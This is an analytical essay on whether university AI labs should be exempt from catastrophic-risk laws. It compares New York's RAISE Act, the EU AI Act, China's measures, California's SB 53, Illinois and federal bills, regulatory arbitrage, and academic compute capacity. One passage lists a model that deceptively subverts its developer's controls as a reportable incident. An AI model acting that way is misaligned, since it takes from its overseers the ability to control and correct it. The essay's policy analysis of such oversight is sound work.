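# Should university AI labs be exempt from catastrophic-risk oversight?

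## The case for exempting universities, in four premises

An academic AI lab is a research group, at a university or a comparable non-profit institute, that builds, adapts or tests AI models. Much of the field began in such groups. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) traces this history from Stanford's AI lab in 1963 to AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto, in 2012. Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine learning models each year than anyone else. Companies have led since then, and in 2023 they produced 51 such models while universities produced 15.

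California, New York and the European Union now have safety laws for developers of the most powerful models. These laws mostly leave universities out, and New York's does so explicitly. They mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one incident. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Supporters and critics of the exemption disagree about whether a university group could cause an event of that size, and whether anyone outside the group should check.

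### How researchers build, adapt and release models

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer uses the model to predict a piece of data, such as the next word in a sentence or the next base in a strand of DNA, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training costs so much because the computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Google spent almost $200 million on computing to develop Gemini Ultra in 2023, according to Klyman and colleagues.

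Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and it can be very cheap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes how Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Their model did not match ChatGPT. They later took it offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

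Anyone who wants to fine-tune a model independently needs its weights. A developer that releases open weights publishes these parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model. The release is hard to undo because other people keep their copies. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites.

Most lawmakers have chosen a compute threshold to pick out the models that concern them. Their rules apply once training uses a set number of arithmetic operations, often 10^26. At 2023 prices, that much computing cost roughly $100 million or more. Anderljung and colleagues saw merits in such a threshold: it is simple and objective, a developer can tell before training starts whether it will be covered, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply.

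They also pointed out two weaknesses in the threshold. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year. And one developer can publish a model below the threshold, which another developer then trains past it. New York's law covers part of that gap because it counts both the original training run and later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

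### What oversight of companies consists of

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises companies' current duties. In California, a developer that has passed the compute threshold and earns more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework for assessing catastrophic risks, working with outside parties and protecting its weights from theft. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

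Developers must also report serious incidents, such as a death resulting from the theft of model weights, or a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours when its law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A dedicated office funded by developers' fees will enforce the New York law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

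Europe relies more on audits and outside testing. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, one way to comply with the AI Act, commit to bringing in independent evaluators for new frontier models unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release.

Full catastrophic-risk oversight means review by someone other than the researchers, with power to ask for changes or stop the work. The California rules fall short of that, because a company writes its own framework and needs nobody's permission to release a model. A university exempt from these rules therefore avoids mostly paperwork, disclosure and liability to fines, and estimates of how much oversight would hinder science should start from those burdens.

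### The argument for exemption

A research exemption is a rule, or a threshold with the same effect, that frees research from duties placed on other AI developers. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Universities lack the means to build catastrophically dangerous systems.
2. Researchers without a product to sell have little reason to cut safety corners.
3. Existing university review catches what danger remains.
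4. More oversight would cost science more than it saves.

Supporters state the premises about means and cost openly. A reader usually has to infer the ones about motives and existing review.

On means, Anderljung and colleagues ask for clear exemptions so that regulation does not overburden small and academic developers, whose models they expect to add very little to overall risk. The gap in computing power between universities and companies supports this expectation. Klyman and colleagues report that academics who have any specialised AI chips typically have between one and eight. Princeton announced a purchase of 300 high-end chips in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. But these figures date from 2024, and the people who document the shortage want governments to end it. Klyman and colleagues point to a Swiss national centre that offers academics more than 10,000 such chips. Some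 non-profits are also raising large sums. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, a research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montréal.

Universities' limited means are also a weak basis for an exemption, because a university that cannot reach 10^26 operations already falls outside a law with that threshold. Naming universities in the law may remove doubt, but it changes the outcome only for a university that crosses the threshold, and the premise about means is false for that university. A coalition of trade and policy groups made a version of this argument in a 2025 letter against the RAISE Act, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They asked why, if the models are inherently dangerous, the law should exempt Empire AI, the computing project that serves New York's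 universities. They concluded that the whole law was unnecessary. Someone who favours both the law and the exemption needs a different argument, based on universities' motives, their existing review, or the value of their research.

Nobody seems to state the premise about motives outright, though it more or less follows from accounts that trace unsafe AI to commercial competition. Among lawmakers, Gounardes (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Senate, comes closest to stating it. In the press release *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, he says the act leaves no company with an incentive to "cut corners or put profits over safety". The release does not mention universities. But if profit is the reason to cut corners, a law that binds companies and spares universities makes sense.

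Other texts base the premise on non-profit status. Klyman and colleagues write that academic research is "driven not by profit but by the pursuit of scientific knowledge", and that it can take a long time because it has no product cycle to meet. LawZero (2025) said at its launch that its non-profit form keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures, which risk compromising AI safety". This is nearly the whole premise, but it concerns a single organisation whose stated purpose is safety. It also covers government pressure, which a university group funded by public grants may not escape even if it avoids market pressure.

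The argument about companies is better developed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that leading AI companies may fall into a race to the bottom, in which each gives up safety to release its next product before its rivals. This implies that universities would be careful only if commercial rewards alone have this effect. Felstead quotes a 2019 definition of the race by Amanda Askell and colleagues, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party believes it is better off defecting. That definition doesn't require revenue, so it would also fit a priority race, in which research teams compete to publish the same finding first and get the credit, provided that the credit matters enough to them. The premise could still hold as a matter of degree, since a research group has no investors and no multi-billion-dollar valuation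 to protect. How strongly competition for credit affects researchers is an empirical question.

The nearest thing to an official statement on existing review is a recital, or explanatory passage, in the EU AI Act. It cites respect for freedom of science as a reason for excluding research, and adds that research should still follow "recognised ethical and professional standards". Most US universities have an institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects, and other countries have similar ethics committees. But the recital contains no evidence that anyone who applies these ethical and professional standards looks for catastrophic risk.

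Supporters argue most forcefully for the premise that regulation would harm academic research. In Fortune (2024) the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the brief by Klyman and colleagues, wrote that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor later vetoed, would "cripple public sector and academic AI research". Li argued that students and academics depend on open-weight models, and that the bill's requirement for a way to shut a model down would discourage developers from releasing them. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers and academic experts among others, made a related complaint that it expected the RAISE Act to weaken New York as a centre of AI innovation. Harm that reaches universities through other developers' models is a reason to regulate companies more lightly, but exempting universities would do little to prevent it. Anderljung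 and colleagues raise a more direct problem, which is that regulation could burden research on AI reliability and safety and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

The four premises fit into one comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a project leads to a catastrophe, *H* the harm if it does, *r* the share of that chance which outside review would remove, and *C* the full cost of the review, including research that it delays or prevents. Review is worth having when

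*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If universities lack the means and the motive to do great harm, *p* is tiny. If existing committees catch the dangerous projects, new review adds little and *r* is small. The premise about cost is that *C* exceeds what remains on the left side. If *H* is California's $1 billion, a $10,000 review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 100,000. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p* in a typical university project, so the dispute depends on indirect evidence about each premise.

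### Low quality, cut corners and catastrophe

That evidence is easy to misread, as a hypothetical case shows. A university group of twelve adapts an open-weight model to virology data so that it predicts how mutations change a virus's behaviour. The group wants to publish the new weights before a conference deadline and knows that a rival group is close to the same result. It has not tested whether the model would help someone make a virus more dangerous, and a proper test could not be finished before the deadline.

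Suppose that in the rush the group skips a comparison with older methods, or lets some test data slip into the training set. The paper will then overstate how well the model works. This is low-quality research, and it mostly hurts other scientists who rely on the paper. Cutting a safety corner is a different failing. It means skipping a precaution one had reason to take, to avoid losing time, money or credit. The group does this if it drops the misuse test to make the deadline. Whether there is also a catastrophic risk depends on what the model can do, who might download it, and whether that person could use its predictions to make a working pathogen.

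The quality of research, the precautions researchers take and the danger of what they release can vary independently. A careless group may publish a model too poor to help anybody, while an excellent group may publish one that also works well for attackers. Researchers can also take every precaution they know of and still release something dangerous, because, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. A study which finds that competition makes scientists sloppier is therefore evidence about the quality of their work. It bears on catastrophic risk only if the same pressure also leads researchers to drop precautions, and if those precautions would have prevented mass harm.

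The evidence against companies has the same gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compares safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, criticises the commercial race for putting an engaging user experience ahead of wider effects on society. It also argues that alignment research overlooks side-effects such as worse answers and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. These faults are real, but they are far less serious than 50 deaths in one incident.

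Laws that use a compute threshold are also hard to apply to the virology group, whose own training run is small. Anderljung and colleagues would leave narrow models, such as one that optimises the virulence of pathogens, to more targeted rules, but they would count a general model as a frontier model if fine-tuning could make it severely dangerous in a single field. Under New York's method of counting, the adapted model could pass the threshold if the original had already done so. The group would still be exempt if it worked at an accredited university in the state, because the law does not apply to such universities when they do academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026).

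## How AI laws treat university research

New York exempts universities by name, which few other places do. The EU exempts research, whoever carries it out. California, Illinois and a bill in Congress set computing and financial thresholds that most universities do not reach. China's rules apply only once someone offers a service to the public. A university can therefore be covered by one of these laws but not another for the same model.

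### New York: an exemption for named institutions

The exemption dates from the RAISE Act's original text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept accredited colleges and universities out of the class of large developers "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". Because of the words "to the extent", a university that also sells access to a model may not keep the exemption for those sales. The bill defined fourteen terms but not "academic research", so somebody will have to decide whether the phrase includes a model that a company sponsored, or one that a university licenses to a hospital.

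The amended act keeps this condition. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that universities are out of scope "to the extent they engage in academic research". The act also exempts the Empire AI Consortium and Institute. Morrison Foerster's summary includes no research condition for that exemption, so Empire AI seems to be exempt whatever it does.

Under a clause in the original bill, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the recipient "shall be considered the large developer" and took on the duties. A company therefore could not have avoided the law by buying a finished model outright from a university. It might have avoided it by leaving the university some small right in the model, since the clause applied only when the seller kept none.

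The clause on transferred rights appears to be gone. It was part of the definition of a large developer, which the amendments replaced with California's revenue test. Gluck describes the two states' definitions as identical except for New York's territorial limit and university exemption, and neither Gluck nor Morrison Foerster mentions such a rule. The amended wording defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a model or initiated its training, and a company that acquires a finished model from a university has arguably done neither.

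The 2025 text may also have excluded public universities, such as the State University of New York and the City University of New York, through its definition of "person". The definition covered individuals, companies and several other private bodies, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". If public universities were already excluded, the named exemption would have mattered mainly for private universities such as Columbia, Cornell and New York University.

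### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Some of the universities exempt from the act belong to the AI Alliance, which fought it. IBM and Meta launched the alliance in 2023 with companies, non-profits and universities as members, including Cornell, New York University and Dartmouth. The act exempts Cornell and New York University both as universities and as members of Empire AI.

The Alliance wrote to New York's lawmakers in 2025 to oppose the bill, and late that year it ran advertisements on Meta's platforms warning that the bill would stifle job growth. The Verge reported in December 2025 that the group had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the advertisements, and that they may have reached more than two million people. The spending was small for technology lobbying. A university's membership in the Alliance doesn't show that it approved the advertisements or knew about them.

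The Alliance itself correctly noted that the law's exemption for universities leaves the safety of academic models unaddressed. It used this gap as a reason to doubt the whole bill, much as the coalition letter used the Empire AI exemption, but the gap is an equally good reason to delete the exemption. No university member seems to have asked for the exemption to be deleted.

### The EU: an exemption for research as an activity

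The EU AI Act exempts research in two places, and neither mentions universities. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" for "the sole purpose ...". Company research laboratories can use this exemption as well as universities. The word "sole" makes it narrow, since a model built for both a paper and a hospital's daily use has two purposes.

Article 2(8) is broader but temporary. It excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", even if the purpose is entirely commercial. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a group that tries its system on the public has to follow the Act's rules for such trials.

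Recital 25 bases both provisions on freedom of science and says the Act "should not undermine research and development activity". It adds that the duties apply in full if a system produced by the research later reaches the market, and that an ordinary AI system does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it for research.

When the exclusion ends therefore depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The Act defines this as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A university that sells access to a model has clearly done this. The case is less clear for a university that publishes open weights for other scientists. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, which suggests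 that the exclusion ends with the upload. But the upload must also be part of a commercial activity. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, non-profit organisations can engage in commercial activity, depending on how regularly they supply the product, its characteristics and their intentions.

Whether a release is commercial is an awkward criterion for catastrophic risk, because someone who downloads a university's model weights to plan an attack gets the same model either way. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act also excludes models that a laboratory has finished but not released, although a thief could already steal their weights.

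### China: an exemption until the public is served

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services that use the technology and are provided to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions and others that develop or use generative AI but, in translation, "have not provided generative AI services to the public".

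The measures therefore treat universities and companies the same, and either can train a model of any size for internal use. The cut-off fits the purpose of the measures, which mostly concern the content that services produce, the data behind them and users' rights. It fits catastrophic risk less well, for the same reason as in Europe. Article 2 also does not mention publishing a model's weights, which gives other people the model without providing a service in the usual sense.

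### California, Illinois and Congress: thresholds of size

California's SB 53 contains no exemption for universities. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in the AI-policy database AGORA, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature did have universities in mind, since it praises the state's "remarkable public and private universities" in its findings, and the act plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be placed within the University of California if possible. California did not exempt CalCompute, although New York exempted its equivalent project by name.

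The act has two tiers. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers. When it releases a model, it must also publish a short transparency report. The report's seven required items include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. The heavier duties, including the safety framework, apply only to *large* frontier developers, and the $500 million revenue test for that category includes affiliates' revenue. Only large developers face civil penalties, so a small college above the compute threshold would have duties in California but could not be fined for neglecting them.

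California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a state senator filed in May, uses California's thresholds for computing and revenue and adds a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party from 2028. It also makes a modest concession to research. A developer must provide a transparency report when it "deploys" a model. Making the model available to others counts as deploying it unless the main purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". California's version of that exception lacks the word "researching". A group in Illinois could therefore share a very large model with other laboratories for study without a report, as long as it did not release the model generally.

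The two states differ more on public universities. SB 53 does not define "person". The California Supreme Court held in 2006 that public school districts were not "persons" subject to suit under the state's False Claims Act, so a public university could argue that SB 53 excludes it, although that ruling interpreted a different statute. The Illinois text does define the word, with a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". This suggests that the law covers Northwestern and the University of Chicago but not the University of Illinois. The University of Illinois's exclusion is uncertain, however, because the list also includes corporations, and the university is legally a public corporation.

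The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) avoids this problem by using the broader word "entity". It defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations, and it does not limit "entity" to companies or private bodies. A university might dispute whether its research counts as commerce, but that would be hard to argue if it charges tuition to students from other states and sells licences to its patents.

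Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, described the bill more narrowly, saying in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The upper tiers match that description. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. It counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

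Even the lowest tier carries substantial duties. All frontier developers would have to report incidents and publish a transparency report that includes risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work, including a university's, on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Orders could be renewed only with a new finding, and a violation could cost $10 million a day.

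Some academic models would probably fall outside these laws, whatever the size of the university. The California and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological material. If it were built from the start for one purpose, it would probably not meet the definition, even if it were dangerous. California's legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need new legislation. The July FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

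### One university under six sets of rules

Suppose an accredited university with $6 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model for academic research, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $300 million on AI over the past three years. Several American universities that run hospitals have revenues of about that size, though this doesn't show that any university could afford such a project.

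| Rules | What decides the matter | Private university | Public university |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Accredited and doing academic research | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU AI Act | Sole purpose of research, or not yet on the market | Exempt for now | Exempt for now |
| China, 2023 measures | No service to the public | Exempt for now | Exempt for now |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | All duties of a large developer | Depends on the meaning of "person" |
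| Illinois, SB 315 (May 2026 text) | The same thresholds | All duties of a large developer, with audits from 2028 | Probably outside |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Over 10^26 operations; upper tiers need $1 billion or more in AI spending | Basic duties and emergency orders | Probably the same |

A revenue test alone does not exclude this university, whose income is twelve times California's limit. The definition covers "annual gross revenues" regardless of source, so tuition, research grants and hospital bills would all seem to count. Legislators presumably chose revenue as a sign of a successful technology company, and it works badly for an institution whose income has little to do with AI. The FRONTIER Act's spending test works better here. Over 36 months the university takes in about $18 billion, far more than the top tier's revenue requirement, but its $300 million of AI spending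 keeps it in the lowest tier.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that California's SB 53 has no such express limit and may apply outside the state. If courts accept that reading, a private university in Manhattan could be exempt under New York's law but still need a safety framework under California's.

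SB 53 produces another odd result by requiring developers to add the revenue of any body that controls them or that they control. If the university keeps a controlling stake in a company founded by its professors, and the company trains a frontier model, it counts as a large developer from its first day. An identical start-up without a university owner would have only the basic duties.

### The bills of late 2026

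The July FRONTIER Act was referred to committee on 23 July and is still pending there, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. For universities in New York, it would replace a state exemption with federal duties.

Members of Congress have since put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

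Their treatment of universities is unclear. Hashim and colleagues do not mention universities and describe the bills as rules for AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, refers to "frontier labs" and to companies that write their own rules, but does not specify whether a campus laboratory could count as a frontier lab. Universities above the threshold would be covered if the drafters keep the July bill's "entity", but not if they write "company" or copy New York's exemption.

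Exempting universities would matter more under the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act than it does under the state laws, because these acts would impose much more than paperwork. The MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside developers and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

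Federal law may also affect universities indirectly. A June 2026 draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue. UIDP, an association of universities and companies that do research together, expected the draft's effects on universities to come "downstream", for example through procurement and research agreements. A company with safety duties may pass some of them on by contract to the academics who use its models.

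### What "non-commercial" can mean

None of the exemptions above tests whether research is "non-commercial", but the argument that researchers without a product have little reason to cut corners depends on that idea. People use the word to describe at least two things, the institution's legal form and how the results will be used, and these can differ. For example, a non-profit university can do research mainly to develop a sponsor's product.

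The EU's 2019 copyright directive offers a reasonable working definition of non-commercial research. It lets research organisations copy material for computer analysis if they work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all their profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that the state recognises. They must also not give preferential access to their results to a company that has decisive influence over them. Some common arrangements are hard to classify under this definition.

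Under France's Cifre scheme, a company employs a doctoral student and a public laboratory supervises the thesis. The company may choose the topic and see every result before anyone else. The university still counts as a research organisation under the directive, because the company has no decisive influence over the university as a whole. This test applies to the institution, but any pressure to hurry falls on the project, so for questions of safety it would be better to apply the test to each project.

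Exemptions for university research are even harder to apply to professors who also work for a company. Geoffrey Hinton worked part-time at Google for a decade while keeping his link with the University of Toronto, and Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta while he was a professor at New York University. Someone with both jobs can develop the same idea on campus and at the company. New York's exemption would depend on whether the university was "engaging in academic research" at the time, which may depend on whose computers trained the model.

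The label on university research can change quickly when academics found a company based on their work, known as a spin-out. The researchers behind AlexNet set up a small company soon after their success in 2012, and Google bought it in 2013. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu AI in 2019, and the university and the company jointly published a large language model in 2022. The original AlexNet research was non-commercial by almost any definition, but the researchers could have guessed that it might make them rich. Researchers who hope to found a company have a commercial motive before there is any company that the law could identify.

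New York's exemption for accredited universities leaves out non-profit institutes. It does not cover LawZero, which has no product to sell, or the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that publishes open-weight models. If lack of profit justifies an exemption, New York's is too narrow. A legislature might reasonably hesitate to widen it, though, because a non-profit can later start a commercial business. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-making subsidiary four years later.

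Academics also build datasets that companies use. Meta trained its Make-A-Video system in 2022 partly on about ten million video clips that a group led from the University of Oxford had collected for research. In 2024 a court in Hamburg held that LAION, a German non-profit that publishes huge lists of captioned images, was doing non-commercial research because it gave its dataset away free to everyone. The court held that it did not matter that companies, which train image generators on such data, were among the users. The case has limited relevance to catastrophic risk because the frontier laws impose their duties on whoever trains a model, so a company that trains on academic data keeps all its duties.

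### Regulatory arbitrage

These mixed arrangements allow regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging work so that it falls under the lighter of two sets of rules. The legal scholar Liane Colonna raised this problem for the EU in *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), written while the Act was still a proposal. Colonna argued that the exemption ignored how modern research brings many public and private bodies into one project. Private firms that were not pursuing benefits for society in good faith might then use the exemption to avoid their duties.

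The final text of the EU's AI Act partly answers Colonna's argument. A firm that calls its product development "research" gains little, because Article 2(8) already covers ordinary development before launch, and that exclusion ends for everyone once the model is on the market. The permanent exemption in Article 2(6) applies only if research is the sole purpose, which a firm with a planned product cannot honestly claim. So the EU's exemption postpones duties more than it removes them. Colonna's argument still applies to the period before launch, when a firm or a university can hold a dangerous model without duties under the Act, and to free releases that might not count as commercial.

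New York's law is easier to get around because its exemption applies to the institution. A company could pay for a training run at a New York university, which would train the model as academic research, publish a paper and transfer the weights to the company. The company could then offer the model to customers without further training. The original bill would have made the company the responsible developer if it acquired all the rights to the model. Under the amended act, the state would probably have to show that the company had "initiated" the training. That is plausible if the company commissioned the run, but much less so if it bought an existing model.

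If a company trained a university's model further, it would still be unclear whether the company was a frontier developer. California and New York both include the original training run when counting a frontier model's operations. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and New York's definition is the same in Gluck's comparison. The company could say that the university used nearly all of that computing power. The Illinois text partly addresses this by releasing the original developer from responsibility for a version that an unaffiliated person creates. That person becomes a frontier developer if they meet the definition for the new version, but the text doesn't resolve whose computing counts.

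For now, a company would have little reason to train a model on campus to avoid regulation. The RAISE Act mostly requires disclosure, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. A training run of this size costs far more, and the company would have to leave its most valuable asset in a university's hands. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval before release, and a delay could let rivals catch up. If Congress copied New York's exemption into such a law without a rule on transferred models, companies would have a much stronger reason to train on campus.

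## Whether universities have the means to cause a catastrophe

The claim that universities lack the means to cause a catastrophe rests mainly on their shortage of computing power, which is severe for most researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four AI chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research organisation Epoch AI identified none from academia.

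### The gap in computing power

A common way to compare computer clusters is to count how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would do the same work. An H100 in a well-run training job performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. A run at the usual legal threshold of 10^26 operations therefore needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours.

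The largest company site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, ahead of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with about 1,019,000. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Universities are also expanding their computing power, from a much lower base. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) planned to open the first phase of Horizon, a national academic supercomputer, in autumn 2026, according to TACC's *Horizon*. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) reports that Horizon will have more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each roughly as powerful as two and a half H100s.

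New York's Empire AI had only 96 H100s when it began running experiments in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*. Its second phase is now running, and University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The third phase should open in late summer 2028, according to University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026) puts the new building's capacity at up to 15 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to electricity, 15 megawatts would support about 18,000 H100-equivalents.

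The times below assume that every chip works on a single training run without interruption.

| Computers | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic researcher, 2024 | 4 | Almost 2,000 years |
| Empire AI, first phase, 2024 | 96 | More than 80 years |
| A cluster of 1,000 chips | 1,000 | Almost 8 years |
| Horizon, 2026 | About 10,000 | Nine to ten months |
| Empire AI, third phase, 2028 | About 18,000 | Five to six months |
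| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1,475,000 | Two days |

Academic clusters are even less suited to such runs than the table suggests, because thousands of researchers share them. *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, by TACC's director (Stanzione, 2026), reports that users of the centre's four largest systems submit 477 jobs an hour, that the machines are effectively full all year, and that no job may run for more than 48 hours. The time limit alone would not prevent a training run, which can save its progress and restart. But to make room for it, the centre would have to turn away most of its other users for most of a year.

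The gap in computing power between universities and companies is likely to grow even as universities approach the legal threshold. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about 200 times the estimate for Empire AI's third phase. But the threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless legislators change it. By late 2028, Empire AI, which New York exempts by name, could probably cross it in half a year if its members agreed to devote the whole machine to one project.

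### The largest models universities have trained

A standard rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

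about a sixteenth of the threshold.

These are the dimensions of Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained with the national supercomputing centre and released in September 2025. It appears to be the largest general-purpose model that a university-led project has trained from scratch. The project's own estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The main run took around 6 million chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, so the figure of 4 × 10^14 slightly overstates university performance. The team thought it could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At that pace, 10^26 operations would take more than three and a half years.

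A second version followed in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 70-billion-parameter model on a further 2 trillion tokens so that it could also process images and sound. The other main examples are K2-V2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, and Marin, an open project led from Stanford.

| Model | Led by | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
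|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1/13 |
| Apertus (2025) | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1/15 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | 70 billion | About 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1/20 |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Stanford | 32 billion | About 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1/80 |

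The limits on what universities can build have shifted quickly. In 2024 Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the newsletter Big Technology that all American universities combined could not build a version of ChatGPT. Less than a year later the Swiss group released a model trained with about twenty times the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3, the 2020 model that the first ChatGPT descended from. Apertus 1.5 was still a national effort, with more than 100 contributors, and companies had moved far ahead by then. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models like theirs, with published data and code, still trail the best open-weight models.

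A general-purpose model that a university trains from scratch is currently unlikely to give an attacker anything that stronger models do not already offer. But university researchers can also build on other people's models, or train specialised ones that need far less computing power.

### Adapting open-weight models

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of specialised text takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/240,000 of the threshold. By the same arithmetic as before, that is about 290 chip-hours, or three days on the four chips a typical academic researcher has. Four chips cannot retrain a model of this size in full, so researchers commonly adjust only a small part of it.

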